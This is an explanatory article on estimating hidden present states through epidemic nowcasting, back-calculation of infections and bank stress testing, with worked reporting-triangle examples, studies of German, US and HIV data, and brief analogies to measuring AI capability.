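# Epidemic nowcasting and bank stress testing as methods for estimating a hidden present state

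## What is a hidden present state, and why do the latest figures mislead?

Epidemiologists and economists use nowcasting to estimate the present or very recent past before the data about it are complete. Bank supervisors use stress tests to calculate what would happen to an institution, usually a bank, under a specified adverse scenario. Both groups use these methods because some quantities matter today but become visible only later, or only through their effects.

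The present value of such a quantity is a hidden state. People can only observe an indicator, a figure that depends on the hidden state but usually arrives late and with some error.

By 12 March 2020, the day before the United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19, the country had recorded 1,514 locally acquired cases and 39 deaths from them. The hidden state was the number of people the virus had infected. *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States* (Perkins, Cavany and colleagues, 2020) simulated the epidemic's spread and estimated a median of 108,689 infections, with a 95% interval from 1,023 to about 14 million. The range is so wide because the study had only one number, the 39 deaths, from which to estimate two unknown parameters, and took the other parameters from studies whose estimates were also uncertain. Even so, in 82.5% of the simulations, infections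 were at least ten times the reported cases.

A bank's hidden state is its solvency, meaning whether its assets are worth more at today's prices than it owes. The indicator is its accounts, which value many bonds and loans at something other than today's price. An unrealized loss is a fall in the market value of an asset the bank hasn't sold. FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025* explains that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, measures these losses for securities as the gap between market value and book value at the end of each quarter. FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile First Quarter 2026* (2026) reports a total of $325.1 billion for all insured banks. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* reported on 1 December that the total had reached $486 billion by the third quarter.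 That quarter had ended two months earlier, and bond prices had moved every trading day since.

The capability of the most advanced AI systems is also a hidden state. Developers train and test a model before they release it, so the most capable system on a given day may be one that only its developer has tried. Most public indicators, such as scores on standard tests, describe models that outsiders can already use.

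### Four ways an indicator goes wrong

Delay is the simplest reason the latest figures mislead. A person who caught Covid-19 in early 2020 typically felt ill after five or six days, and those who needed hospital care went in some days later. From 13 March the UK tested people with symptoms only if they reached hospital, so their infections could not be counted until they got there. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, compared estimates from several places and found that the mean time from infection to hospital was at least nine days in all of them except Singapore. Deaths come later still. In simulations by Perkins and colleagues, people who had caught the virus by 12 March would account for a median of 827 further deaths, compared with the 39 already recorded.

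Waiting for late reports corrects for delay but not for incomplete ascertainment. Ascertainment is the share of events that are ever recorded, and it falls short when people have no symptoms or mild ones, or cannot get a test. Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, estimated that surveillance had detected about 9 in 1,000 US infections and 35 in 1,000 European ones by 8 March 2020. Part of that shortfall is probably delay, since the estimate compares cases reported by that date with all infections by that date. The confirmed share was much higher a year later, at 1 in 2.3 infections according to *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*.

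Estimates still disagree in hindsight. The same work estimated that the virus had infected 19.7% of Americans by 7 March 2021. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states*, which models reporting delay and ascertainment separately, gave 28% for a date two months earlier. The two estimates cannot both be right, even though most of the delayed reports had arrived by then.

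A low ascertainment rate does little to distort the trend in cases unless the rate changes. Pellis and colleagues point out that if a country records one infection in fifty every week, its case count still doubles when infections double. In the US, however, Perkins and colleagues estimate that the chance of surveillance detecting a local infection with symptoms fell to 1.5% on 24 February 2020, then rose to 17.6% on 12 March as testing expanded. Both figures are very uncertain, but taken at face value they imply that better detection alone would have multiplied reported cases nearly twelvefold in seventeen days. Much of the apparent growth of the epidemic would then have come from the growth of testing. One remedy is to check case counts against a second indicator that depends less on testing. Pellis and colleagues used hospital and intensive-care occupancy in Italy, which grew about as fast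 as confirmed cases there, so the speed of growth they found was not an artefact of testing.

Measurement error occurs when an event is recorded with the wrong value. Silverman, Hupert and Washburne (2020), in *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2*, list the high false-negative rate of the standard laboratory test as a cause of undercounting, separately from scarce tests and symptomless infections. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but a test that misses a fixed fraction of infections always errs in the same direction, so running ten times as many tests gives a more precise estimate with the same bias. Banks have a similar problem with loans that nobody trades, because someone has to guess their price. An AI model's test score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers put into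 drawing out what the model can do, and weak elicitation lowers the score.

Finally, people conceal things and game the figures. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a national study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, while observers saw that nearly 90% were not complying. In the paper's simulations, this kind of misreporting led a health authority to overestimate compliance and to bring the epidemic under control later. Gaming is harder to correct than ordinary error because it responds to incentives. An adjustment that worked last year may fail once the people reporting know about it or have more at stake. A bank in difficulty wants to look sound. An AI developer wants high scores to show customers, but might prefer low ones where a high score would bring restrictions.

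These faults can look alike from outside. Hallett notes in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the second report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, that scientists became aware in early 2020 that China had substantially more cases than its official figures showed. Slow reporting, scarce tests, inaccurate tests or suppression would each produce such a gap. They call for quite different corrections, but we can't tell them apart from the size of the gap alone.

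### Delay under exponential growth

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the hidden state is changing. Suppose infections grow exponentially at rate r, so that the total up to time t is proportional to e^(rt), and suppose every infection enters the record exactly L days after it happens. Today's record then contains the infections up to L days ago, a total proportional to e^(r(t-L)). Divide the recorded total by the true one and the visible share is

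e^(-rL)

The visible share of infections does not depend on the size of the epidemic. Since r equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the share halves for every doubling that fits into the delay. With a doubling time of 3 days and a delay of 12 days, four doublings fit, so one sixteenth of infections are visible.

Without exponential growth, the same delay affects the running total less and less over time. If 100 people a day catch a disease and reports take 12 days, the record is always 1,200 infections short, which is 12% of the total after 100 days but only 1.2% after 1,000. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) shows that the share of events reported so far approaches 1 whenever events arrive at a constant or polynomially growing rate. Under exponential growth, that share settles at a fixed level below 1, because most events are always recent.

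The same arithmetic applies to anything that grows this way. If a measure of AI capability doubled every 4 months and outsiders saw each figure 6 months late, the measure would double one and a half times during the delay, and the true figure would be about 2.8 times the visible one. The 4 and 6 months are only illustrative, and the calculation needs a measure that can meaningfully double, unlike a test score capped at 100%.

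Real delays vary from case to case. The delay distribution gives the probability that an event becomes visible after each possible length of time. For a variable delay D, the visible share is the average of e^(-rD), as Britton and Scalia Tomba derive. Putting the mean delay into the simpler formula instead can give a badly wrong answer. Take a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve often used for waiting times, with shape k and scale θ. Its mean is kθ and the visible share is (1 + rθ)^(-k). With shape 4 and scale 3 days, the mean is 12 days. At a doubling time of 3 days, about 1 in 8.2 infections is visible, roughly twice the share under a fixed 12-day delay. The share is higher because some infections are reported quickly, and those reports include infections from the last few days, when infections were most numerous. An exponential delay (shape 1) with the same mean would leave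 1 in 3.8 visible. A health department that knew only the mean delay could not tell whether to multiply its count by 4 or by 16.

When growth is slower, the shape of the delay distribution matters much less. Britton and Scalia Tomba simulated 1,000 outbreaks resembling the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic, with a doubling time of about 18 days and a mean delay of about 10 days. When the authorities had received 4,500 notifications, an average of 1,900 more people had been infected but not yet counted. The ratio of notified to infected averaged 0.70, as the formula predicts, and lay between 0.68 and 0.72 in 95% of runs. A fixed delay of 10 days would have given 0.68.

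That result is encouraging, but the simulators knew the growth rate and the delay distribution. In a real outbreak both have to be estimated from the same incomplete data, and the delays seen so far are a biased sample. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) describes two related causes. One is right truncation: the data omit events that have happened but not yet been reported, and these disproportionately have long delays. The other is that recent infections dominate in a growing epidemic, and they can be in the data only if their delays were short. In the gamma example above, the delays of the cases already reported would average about 7 days, not 12. Using those delays in the formula would suggest that about 1 in 4 infections was visible, when the true figure was 1 in 8. The correction would therefore be too small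 during growth, when a large one is needed.

Errors in the growth rate r distort the estimate similarly, because r is in the exponent. In March 2020 the consensus of SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, was that cases doubled every 5 to 6 days. Pellis and colleagues estimated 3 days and presented this to the government's modelling advisers on 20 March. Over a nine-day delay, cases grow eightfold if they double every 3 days, but only about threefold if they double every 5.5 days. UK cases rose about eightfold in the nine days after the first national measure, the 13 March request that people with symptoms isolate themselves.

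When infections are falling, the error reverses and reported cases overstate current infections. If daily infections halve every 12 days and reports take 12 days, today's reported cases are twice today's infections. Pellis and colleagues warn that after restrictions ease, infections can build up for several days while reported cases are still falling.

The harm caused by delay is harder to establish, because nobody can rerun an epidemic. Hallett concluded that a UK lockdown one week before 23 March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. Slow decisions as well as slow data caused that week's delay. A simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* examines the effect of slow data separately. It compares a policy that responds to hospital counts 14 days old with one that responds to public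 testing 2 days old. With the fresher data, cumulative cases were 80% lower and restrictions were slightly milder on average. The model is stylised, and part of the benefit arose because the policy with fresher data could also react more strongly.

### Completing a count, inferring a cause, testing a response

People use "estimating the present" for tasks that differ in what would count as success.

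Sometimes estimating a hidden present state means completing a partial count. Hospital records may show only some of the people who fell ill last Monday, and the task is to estimate how many will eventually appear. These incomplete counts always dip at the right-hand edge of a graph plotted by date of illness, whether or not the epidemic is slowing. Epidemiologists set them out in a table called a reporting triangle. NFIDD's *Introduction to nowcasting*, from a course on infectious disease dynamics, defines the aim as predicting what the series will look like once all the delayed reports are in. A great advantage of such estimates is that anyone can check them a few weeks later, when the reports have arrived.

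Inferring a cause from a delayed effect is harder. Nobody records the moment of infection, only the illness, positive test or death that follows, so the analyst has to work backwards through the delay distribution. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) distinguishes this step from "nowcasting" in the narrow sense of completing a count, and starts from dates of symptom onset where possible. The delay from infection to symptoms is shorter than the delay to a report, and mostly independent of the reporting system. No complete list of infections will ever become available, so the estimates can only be checked against other indirect evidence, such as antibody surveys.

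Completing a count and inferring a cause both estimate the present state, whereas a stress test estimates what would happen in a hypothetical scenario. Memon and colleagues illustrate this distinction with hospital admissions in two simulated epidemics. The epidemics have identical histories but diverge once one of them gets earlier vaccination and stricter mask rules. No extrapolation from their shared history could reveal that difference.

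Suppose two banks each hold $100 million of government bonds paying 4% and owe depositors $92 million. The first bank's bonds mature in one year and the second's in seven. With market rates at 4%, both banks have $8 million to absorb losses, so even a perfect estimate of their present solvency would rank them equal. If rates rise to 6%, the one-year bonds lose about $2 million of their value and the seven-year bonds about $11 million, which is more than the second bank can absorb. The longer maturity of its bonds already made the second bank vulnerable, but a stress test reveals this only if its scenario includes a large enough rise in rates. Both banks would pass a test in which rates fell. And if the second bank had already lost $5 million that its accounts did not show, a test starting from those accounts would miss that loss too.

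Public indicators lag for both AI capability and society's dependence on AI. Measuring capability is mostly a matter of estimating a present state, as in nowcasting. Dependence is the loss that would remain if AI systems failed or disappeared and people adapted as far as they could, so estimating it is more like stress testing. Two hospitals could report identical use of AI but differ in their dependence on it because only one has kept its staff in practice at doing the work by hand.

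## How do epidemiologists count cases that have not been reported yet?

If half of all cases reach the health department on the day they occur, and 60 reports have arrived for today, today's total will probably end up near 120. Almost every method for completing a partial count divides the reports received so far by the share of cases expected to have been reported by then. That share is hard to know because it has to be estimated from the same incomplete reports and can change without anyone noticing.

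### The reporting triangle

The reporting triangle has a row for each date on which cases occurred and a column for each possible delay. In the example below, laboratories report 50% of cases on the same day, 80% by the next day and all of them by the day after that. It is Wednesday evening, so the cells for reports due on Thursday and Friday are still empty, and the filled cells form the triangle.

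| Date of event | Same day | Next day | Day after | Reported so far | Share reported | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Tuesday | 55 | 33 | – | 88 | 80% | 110 |
| Wednesday | 60 | – | – | 60 | 50% | 120 |

Dividing each raw total (100, 88 and 60) by the share of that day's cases reported so far gives 100, 110 and 120. Cases are therefore rising by about 10% a day, even though the raw totals make the outbreak look like it is dying out.

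Suppose same-day reporting has fallen to 40%, perhaps because a laboratory is short of staff. The same 60 reports would then mean 150 cases. The health department can't tell from Wednesday's row whether there were 120 cases with 50% reported that day or 150 with 40% reported, because both would produce 60 reports.

The estimate is unstable when only a small share of cases has been reported. In Puerto Rico, the dengue surveillance system processed only about 4% of cases in the week the patients fell ill, as McGough, Johansson and colleagues report in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (2020). Each early report therefore adds 25 cases to the estimate, and a week with no early reports gives an estimate of zero, however many people are ill. The software package baselinenowcast avoids this zero by adding one minus the share to the count before dividing by the share. With a 4% share, zero reports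 then give an estimate of 24 cases. The adjustment hardly matters for larger counts. Wednesday's 60 reports, for example, would give an estimate of 121 instead of 120.

### Where the shares come from

Insurers faced this problem before epidemiologists did. They have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but not yet been reported, and actuaries estimate the missing claims with a method called the chain ladder. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, note the similarity to estimating infections that have occurred but are not yet in the records.

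The chain ladder measures how much a row's total usually grows from one column to the next, using only rows in which both columns are filled in. In the table, Monday and Tuesday together have 105 same-day reports and 63 next-day reports, so a total grows by a factor of 168/105, or 1.6, on the second day. Only Monday has the third column filled in, and its total grew from 80 to 100, a factor of 1.25. Wednesday's estimate is therefore 60 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 120. The factors also give the share of cases reported by each day, which is 1/(1.6 × 1.25) = 50% by the first day and 1/1.25 = 80% by the second. A real triangle would have dozens of rows, so no factor would depend on a single day's cases.

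Adding up every column to find the share of reports that came on the same day ignores right truncation. Wednesday's row can contribute only same-day reports, so it inflates their share. The columns sum to 165, 63 and 20, which makes the same-day share 67%. The three days then correct to 100, 96 and 90, and the outbreak still appears to be shrinking. However, *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* advises against adjusting for both truncation and the epidemic's growth, because the two adjustments overlap and together make delays look too long.

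In 1994 the statistician Jerald Lawless put the calculation on a firmer footing. Lawless worked backwards from the longest delay. For each delay d, take the reports that came after exactly d days and divide them by the reports that came within d days, again using only rows old enough to show both:

g(d) = (reports with delay d) / (reports with delay d or less)

In the table, g(2) is 20/100, or 0.2, and g(1) is 63/168, or 0.375. The share reported by the next day is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the share reported on the same day is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. These are the same shares the chain-ladder method gives, but Lawless derived them as maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed reports most probable. Lawless also gave a margin of error for the estimated totals.

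### A distribution for the empty cells

That margin relied on a bell-curve approximation, which fits small daily counts badly. The problem came up in Germany in 2011, when contaminated sprouts caused one of the largest outbreaks of toxin-producing *E. coli* ever recorded. The outbreak gave 855 people haemolytic-uraemic syndrome, a complication that can destroy the kidneys. Reports took time to pass from each hospital to its local health department, then to the state, and then to the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. In Hamburg, 48 people with the syndrome already had symptoms when the first sign of an outbreak reached the local authorities, as Tahden, Manitz and colleagues found in *Epidemiological and Ecological Characterization of the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Hamburg, Germany* (2016).

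Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, went back to these data and treated both the delays and the daily number of patients as unknowns with probability distributions. Later models keep the core of their approach. If λ(t) is the expected number of events on day t, and p(t,d) is the probability that an event on that day takes d days to appear, then the expected number of reports in a cell is

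μ(t,d) = λ(t) × p(t,d)

The actual number scatters around μ, and is usually modelled with a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + μ²/φ. A smaller φ means more scatter. The Poisson distribution, whose variance is μ, suits events that arrive independently, but reports often don't, since a laboratory may upload a week's backlog at once. For the 36 next-day reports that should arrive on Thursday in the example, the Poisson standard deviation is 6, but the negative binomial with φ = 10 gives about 13. When New York City's health department evaluated its Covid-19 nowcasts from spring 2020, the negative binomial version had smaller errors and more reliable intervals than the Poisson one, according to *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*.

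To fit such a model, a computer draws many combinations of λ and p that are compatible with the triangle. For each combination, it fills the empty cells at random and adds the reports already received. The spread of the resulting totals gives the interval. Recent days have more empty cells, so their intervals are wider.

The Poisson and negative binomial formulas leave out something obvious about epidemics, which is that this week's cases infect next week's. McGough and colleagues used it in a method called NobBS, short for Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing. It has a smooth prior, an assumption made before looking at the latest reports that the number of events rarely jumps. A common form of this prior is a random walk:

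log λ(t) ~ Normal(log λ(t−1), σ²)

The prior is that each day's expected count is probably close to the previous day's in percentage terms. Epidemiologists estimate σ, the typical size of the daily change, from the data. The prior makes the estimated count depend more on recent days when early reports are scarce, but hardly matters when reports are plentiful.

McGough and colleagues compared NobBS with a version of the Höhle and an der Heiden method that lacked this link between weeks. On 989 weeks of dengue data, the older method produced an estimate in only 55% of weeks, because it needed at least one early report. In those weeks, its relative error was more than twice that of NobBS. On influenza-like illness in the United States, where over 80% of reports arrive in the same week, the older method's central estimates were slightly better, but its 95% intervals were so narrow that they never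 contained the true count in 170 weeks. The NobBS intervals were too wide for influenza-like illness, where they contained the true count every week, and too narrow for dengue, where they contained it in 87% of weeks.

The software package epinowcast, a descendant of the model that Höhle and an der Heiden published in 2014, models reporting delays in more detail. According to its *Model definition and implementation*, the probability that a case not yet reported will be reported today can depend on both the date the case occurred and today's date. If a records office processes few reports on a Sunday, for example, reports of cases from all earlier days are delayed at once, which only an effect tied to the report date can represent.

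### One model or several steps

Many health agencies estimate the reporting delays, correct the case counts, and then use a separate program to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, from the corrected counts. Each step uses the previous step's output as data, so the later estimates omit the earlier uncertainty unless someone reruns the later steps many times.

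The stages can also be inconsistent with each other. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* shows this using simulated epidemics, where the true numbers are known. The first stage used a random-walk prior, which assumes that cases tend to stay at their recent level, so its corrected counts were too low while the epidemic was growing and too high while it was shrinking. Because flatter counts imply steadier transmission, the second stage's estimates of the reproduction number were too close to 1.

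A joint model, in which past infections generate new ones and those generate the reports, avoided this and scored better during growth and decline. At the peak it overshot, because it kept extrapolating the recent growth until the reports showed otherwise. Two weeks later the approaches gave much the same answers. Some of the joint model's advantage came from the choice of prior, since a stepwise version whose prior allowed for trends lost most of its bias. Joint estimation seems most worthwhile for the most recent days of a fast-moving epidemic, which are also the days officials most want to know about.

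### Eight nowcasts in real time

Most studies of nowcasting test a method on old data. The best test under real conditions is *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023). The researchers registered their scoring rules in advance and collected estimates from eight teams every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Six of the teams were academic, one was at the Robert Koch Institute and one was at the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

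The target was the number of people per 100,000 who tested positive within a seven-day period and were hospitalised. German authorities counted these patients by the date a health office registered the positive test. Someone who tested positive on 1 December and entered hospital on the 12th therefore raised the figure for 1 December. The first published figure included only 50–60% of the eventual total. It reached about 85% after 14 days and was still more than 3% short after 70 days.

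Politicians had tied Covid-19 restrictions to this indicator, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9, and applied them to the first, uncorrected figure. A fixed published number is unambiguous in law, but the same first figure could lead to different final figures in different states. Same-day completeness was over 75% in Bremen and under 50% in Saxony, so a first figure of 3 would typically have grown to less than 4 in Bremen but to more than 6 in Saxony, past the next threshold.

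Each team gave a central estimate and several intervals for that day and each of the previous 28. The organisers scored them against the final values, taken from the data as they stood on 8 August 2022. The score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the final value falls outside it. If the final value is 140, an interval from 110 to 130 scores 20 + 40 × 10 = 420, while one from 95 to 145 scores 50. Lower scores are better, so the rule penalises intervals that miss the final value and intervals that are wider than necessary. The study's main measure, the weighted interval score, combines the scores of intervals at three levels with the error of the central estimate. The organisers also measured coverage, the fraction of intervals that contained the final value, which should be 95% for 95% intervals.

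Pooled over all the days, most teams cut the error of the uncorrected figures by about 80%, and the best by about 90%. But nearly all the teams' intervals were too narrow, and for dates four weeks back, some teams' intervals rarely contained the final value, even though the data for those dates were nearly complete. Most teams had ignored delays longer than about 40 days, so as reports came in, their intervals narrowed around a number that was slightly too low.

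The winning method, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, allowed for delays of up to 84 days and used confirmed cases to predict admissions instead of relying on early hospital reports alone. Part of its lead was probably luck. Wolffram and colleagues suspect that it tended to overpredict, and that this offset a maximum delay that was still too short. When they counted only admissions reported within 40 days, the average of all the teams' estimates did best. That average had also done best for the most recent days in the main comparison, but it was biased downward for older dates because most of the methods in it were.

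A more dependable lesson is to base uncertainty intervals on the errors of a method's own earlier nowcasts. The two methods with the best coverage did this instead of deriving their intervals from a statistical model. A third team later adopted the approach, reran its estimates and got better coverage.

### A simple method as a yardstick

One of those two methods was little more than the chain ladder with intervals based on past errors. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025) turned it into the baselinenowcast package in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. The software rebuilds the triangle as it stood on many past dates, makes a nowcast from each, and compares it with the reports that arrived later. While checking the package against the original German code, they found a bug that had distorted the width of the original intervals. Fixing it improved the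 national score by 12%, so the simple method had been competitive with more complex ones even with the bug.

On the German data, the package's 50% intervals contained the final value 55% of the time, and its 95% intervals 96% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate its performance relative to the eight teams. Johnson and colleagues counted only reports that arrived within 40 days, which removed the very long delays that had hurt the teams' results. They also used a cleaned-up final dataset, because nobody had systematically archived the daily versions of the triangle.

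They then tested the package on laboratory-confirmed norovirus cases in England, nowcasting every Sunday from November 2023 to March 2024. Its 90% intervals contained the final count 90% of the time. Repeating the previous week's counts gave 2.3 times as much error. Two more complex models had less error than the package, epinowcast by 11% and a regression model from an earlier English study by 35%. Still, most of the improvement over repeating the previous week's counts came from the package's simple correction.

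A setting that reduces error for one disease can increase it for another. Estimating the delays separately for each day of the week reduced error by 7% on the German data but increased it by 26% or 51% on the norovirus data, depending on how much history the method used. A separate estimate for Mondays requires data from many Mondays, so the method had to use data from months earlier, and reporting had changed since then. Using delays estimated from other groups of people can also increase error. For German children under five, using the national delays more than doubled the error because reports about young children arrived faster than average.

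### When the delays change

All these methods use past delays to interpret today's reports, so they fail when the delays change. In mid-November 2021, Covid-19 patients overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony, reporting slowed suddenly, and most of the German nowcasts for the state were too low. This kind of failure is dangerous because overloaded hospitals report late, so the estimate falls furthest below the true number when the epidemic is at its worst. The organisers warned about the problem on their website.

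Faster reporting causes the opposite error. On 23 May 2011, German authorities asked health offices to pass on suspected cases of the kidney syndrome directly, without the usual quality checks. Anyone who kept dividing by the old, smaller shares would have overestimated the outbreak. Deleted records have a similar effect. In January 2022, Bremen removed a batch of hospital admissions from its data, presumably because they were errors, and the nowcasts made the day before were much too high.

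The obvious fix is to estimate delays from a shorter stretch of history. In New York City, a two-week window worked better than a three-week one. But short windows are noisy, and *Bayesian imputation of COVID‐19 positive test counts for nowcasting under reporting lag* points out that the same window must also be used to estimate how much cases normally vary from day to day, which requires a longer history. That study's model separates the two tasks and uses only the latest two weeks to estimate reporting. A shorter history isn't always better, though. On the German data, Johnson and colleagues found that halving the history made the scores 8% worse and doubling it made them 6% better.

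When modelers know why reporting delays change, they can include the cause in the model. Höhle and an der Heiden let the delays shift on 23 May. In the study of joint models, the Swiss analysis treated public holidays as Sundays. After Easter 2022, by contrast, the combined German nowcast was well below the final figure because the holiday had delayed more reports than usual. If a model can't account for a known disturbance, an agency can choose not to publish the estimates. *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak* reports that New York City's team stopped displaying weekend estimates because its method did not account for the day of the week.

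A second indicator can also help if it is reported through a different office. Wolffram and colleagues cite work on Swedish Covid-19 deaths in which adding reported cases and intensive-care admissions improved the nowcasts. But using another indicator requires a new assumption. The Ilmenau method relied on a stable ratio of admissions to confirmed cases, and when the milder Omicron variant arrived in January 2022, that ratio fell and the method's estimates were too high.

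No repair can determine the true total on the first day of an unannounced change in reporting. In the Wednesday example, Thursday's reports help distinguish the two possibilities. About 36 more reports should arrive if there were 120 cases and reporting was normal, or about 60 if there were 150 cases and the laboratory catches up to its usual 80% by the second day. Until then, an interval must include both totals to reflect the uncertainty. Intervals built from past errors will be that wide only if reporting has slowed before.

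### Checking against the final count

The method works because final counts eventually arrive, so epidemiologists can check their estimates against them. They also calculate the delay shares from late reports. The German teams learned from these reports that their intervals were too narrow, and why.

To score estimates against a final count, researchers have to define which count is final. The German study used the data as they stood on 8 August 2022, which allowed 259 days for reports to arrive for the first day of the comparison but only 100 for the last. Reports kept coming after that date, and most teams' scores got worse as later versions of the data were used to judge them. Wolffram and colleagues concluded that it would have been better to count the reports arriving within a fixed delay, the same for every date. Infections never get a final count, and economists have a harder version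 of this problem because statistical offices can revise output figures years later.

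## How can past infections be reconstructed from later diagnoses and deaths?

Back-calculation means reconstructing the timing of earlier events, such as infections, from later ones, such as deaths. Everyone who dies of an infection today caught it on some earlier day, so the expected deaths on day t are a sum over the earlier days:

D(t) = p × [I(t−1) f(1) + I(t−2) f(2) + I(t−3) f(3) + …]

Here I(t−1) is the number of people infected the day before, p is the fatality rate, and f(k) is the probability that a fatal infection takes k days to kill. This kind of sum is called a convolution. Epidemiologists know the deaths and want the infections, so they have to work backwards from deaths to infections, which is called deconvolution.

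### A three-day example

A hypothetical disease kills 1% of the people who catch it. Of those who die, 25% die one day after infection, 50% after two days and 25% after three. If 4,000 people catch it on Monday, 8,000 on Tuesday, 4,000 on Wednesday and nobody on any other day, these infections will cause 40, 80 and 40 deaths. Thursday's deaths are a quarter of the first 40, half of the 80 and a quarter of the last 40, which makes 60.

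| Day | Actual infections | Deaths | Infections calculated if Tuesday had 11 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4,000 | 0 | 4,400 |
| Tuesday | 8,000 | 10 | 7,200 |
| Wednesday | 4,000 | 40 | 5,200 |
| Thursday | 0 | 60 | −1,600 |
| Friday | 0 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Saturday | 0 | 10 | no deaths yet |

Infections can be worked out backwards from deaths, starting with Tuesday's 10. Those deaths can only come from Monday's infections, and they are a quarter of the deaths those infections will cause, so Monday had 4,000 infections. Monday's infections also account for 20 of Wednesday's 40 deaths. The other 20 are a quarter of the deaths that Tuesday's infections will cause, so Tuesday had 8,000 infections. The same method gives the infections for each later day.

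This works perfectly only if the data contain no noise. If one more person happens to die on Tuesday, the same arithmetic gives the estimates in the last column of the table, including minus 1,600 infections on Thursday. The error changes sign and grows by 400 infections each day.

Reconstructing infections from deaths is unstable because variable delays spread the deaths from one day's infections over many days. If 1% of infections were fatal, with half of those deaths coming an even number of days after infection and half an odd number, then 1,000 infections every day would cause 10 deaths every day. So would 2,000 infections on alternate days with none in between. Statisticians would say the infection history is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of death data could show which of the two histories occurred. Real delays rarely even out the deaths so exactly, but quite different infection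 histories can still produce nearly the same deaths.

Analysts therefore have to add an assumption. They can rule out negative infection counts, penalise jagged curves, or use a model in which each day's infections come from earlier ones. Their choice affects the estimate. Too little smoothing produces waves that never happened, while a sudden drop in infections looks gradual if the curve is smoothed too much.

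Estimates of the most recent infections are the least certain. By Saturday evening, Friday's infections have caused only a quarter of their eventual deaths, so each of those deaths represents 400 infections instead of 100, and Saturday's infections have caused no deaths yet. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* describes a correction for Covid-19 that uses the probability that an infection on a given day would have shown up in the data by now. The correction is similar to completing a partial count and has the same weakness when that probability is close to zero.

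Death counts alone also can't show how many people were infected, because half as many infections at twice the fatality rate would produce the same number of deaths. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) cites worldwide estimates that 2.0% of known Covid-19 cases ended in death with the Delta variant and 0.7% with Omicron. Using the Delta figure after Omicron took over would have given about a third of the true number of cases. The usual way to track the fatality rate in real time is to divide today's deaths by the cases of some weeks earlier, but Goldwasser found that this method is also significantly biased.

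### HIV, and a delay that changed

Without treatment, the median time from HIV infection to an AIDS diagnosis is about ten years. In the 1980s, statisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail used back-calculation to estimate how many Americans already had the virus. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* describes the classic version. The analyst assumes a total number of infections and a curve of infection dates, then uses the incubation distribution to calculate the share of infected people whom doctors would diagnose with AIDS in each period and the share still undiagnosed. The analyst chooses the total and curve that make the recorded diagnoses most probable.

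In late 1989, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, brought specialists together to compare estimates of how many Americans were living with HIV. Karon, Dondero and colleagues report in *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* that back-calculations ranged from 650,000 to 1.4 million, compared with 420,000 to 1.65 million in 1987. Blood surveys suggested 800,000 to 1.2 million, and CDC settled on about 1 million.

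By then treatment had begun to undermine the calculation. In mid-1987 the growth in AIDS diagnoses slowed, most visibly among gay and bisexual men in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, had become available that year and delayed the onset of AIDS. An analyst who keeps the incubation period fixed can account for the missing diagnoses only by lowering the estimate of past infections. New infections among gay men probably had fallen in the early 1980s, so part of that reduction may have been right. But specialists thought the slowdown was too abrupt to result from fewer infections alone, because incubation periods vary by many years and even a sudden fall in infections would affect diagnoses only gradually.

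Gail and colleagues calculated that treating 5,000 to 7,000 gay and bisexual men in early 1987 could account for the change. Distribution records for the drug suggested that about 4,000 such men had received it between March and September before developing AIDS. These numbers are close enough to make treatment a plausible major cause, though Karon and colleagues did not settle exactly how much of the change it explained.

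Brookmeyer changed the model so that the incubation period could lengthen from July 1987. According to CDC's statistical appendix, the model assumed that treatment cut the risk of progression by 65% and reached 10% of people in the early stage of infection and 50% of those in the late stage. The model then fitted the diagnoses well, but this is weak evidence for those percentages because fewer past infections would also have lowered the number of diagnoses.

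Another analyst, Joel Hay, kept the incubation period fixed and used somewhat lower case counts. The results implied only about 10,000 new infections among adults and adolescents from 1986 to 1988. CDC didn't use that result for its projections because repeated testing of military personnel showed that there must have been many more infections. Karon and colleagues estimated that there were at least 40,000 new infections in 1989 alone.

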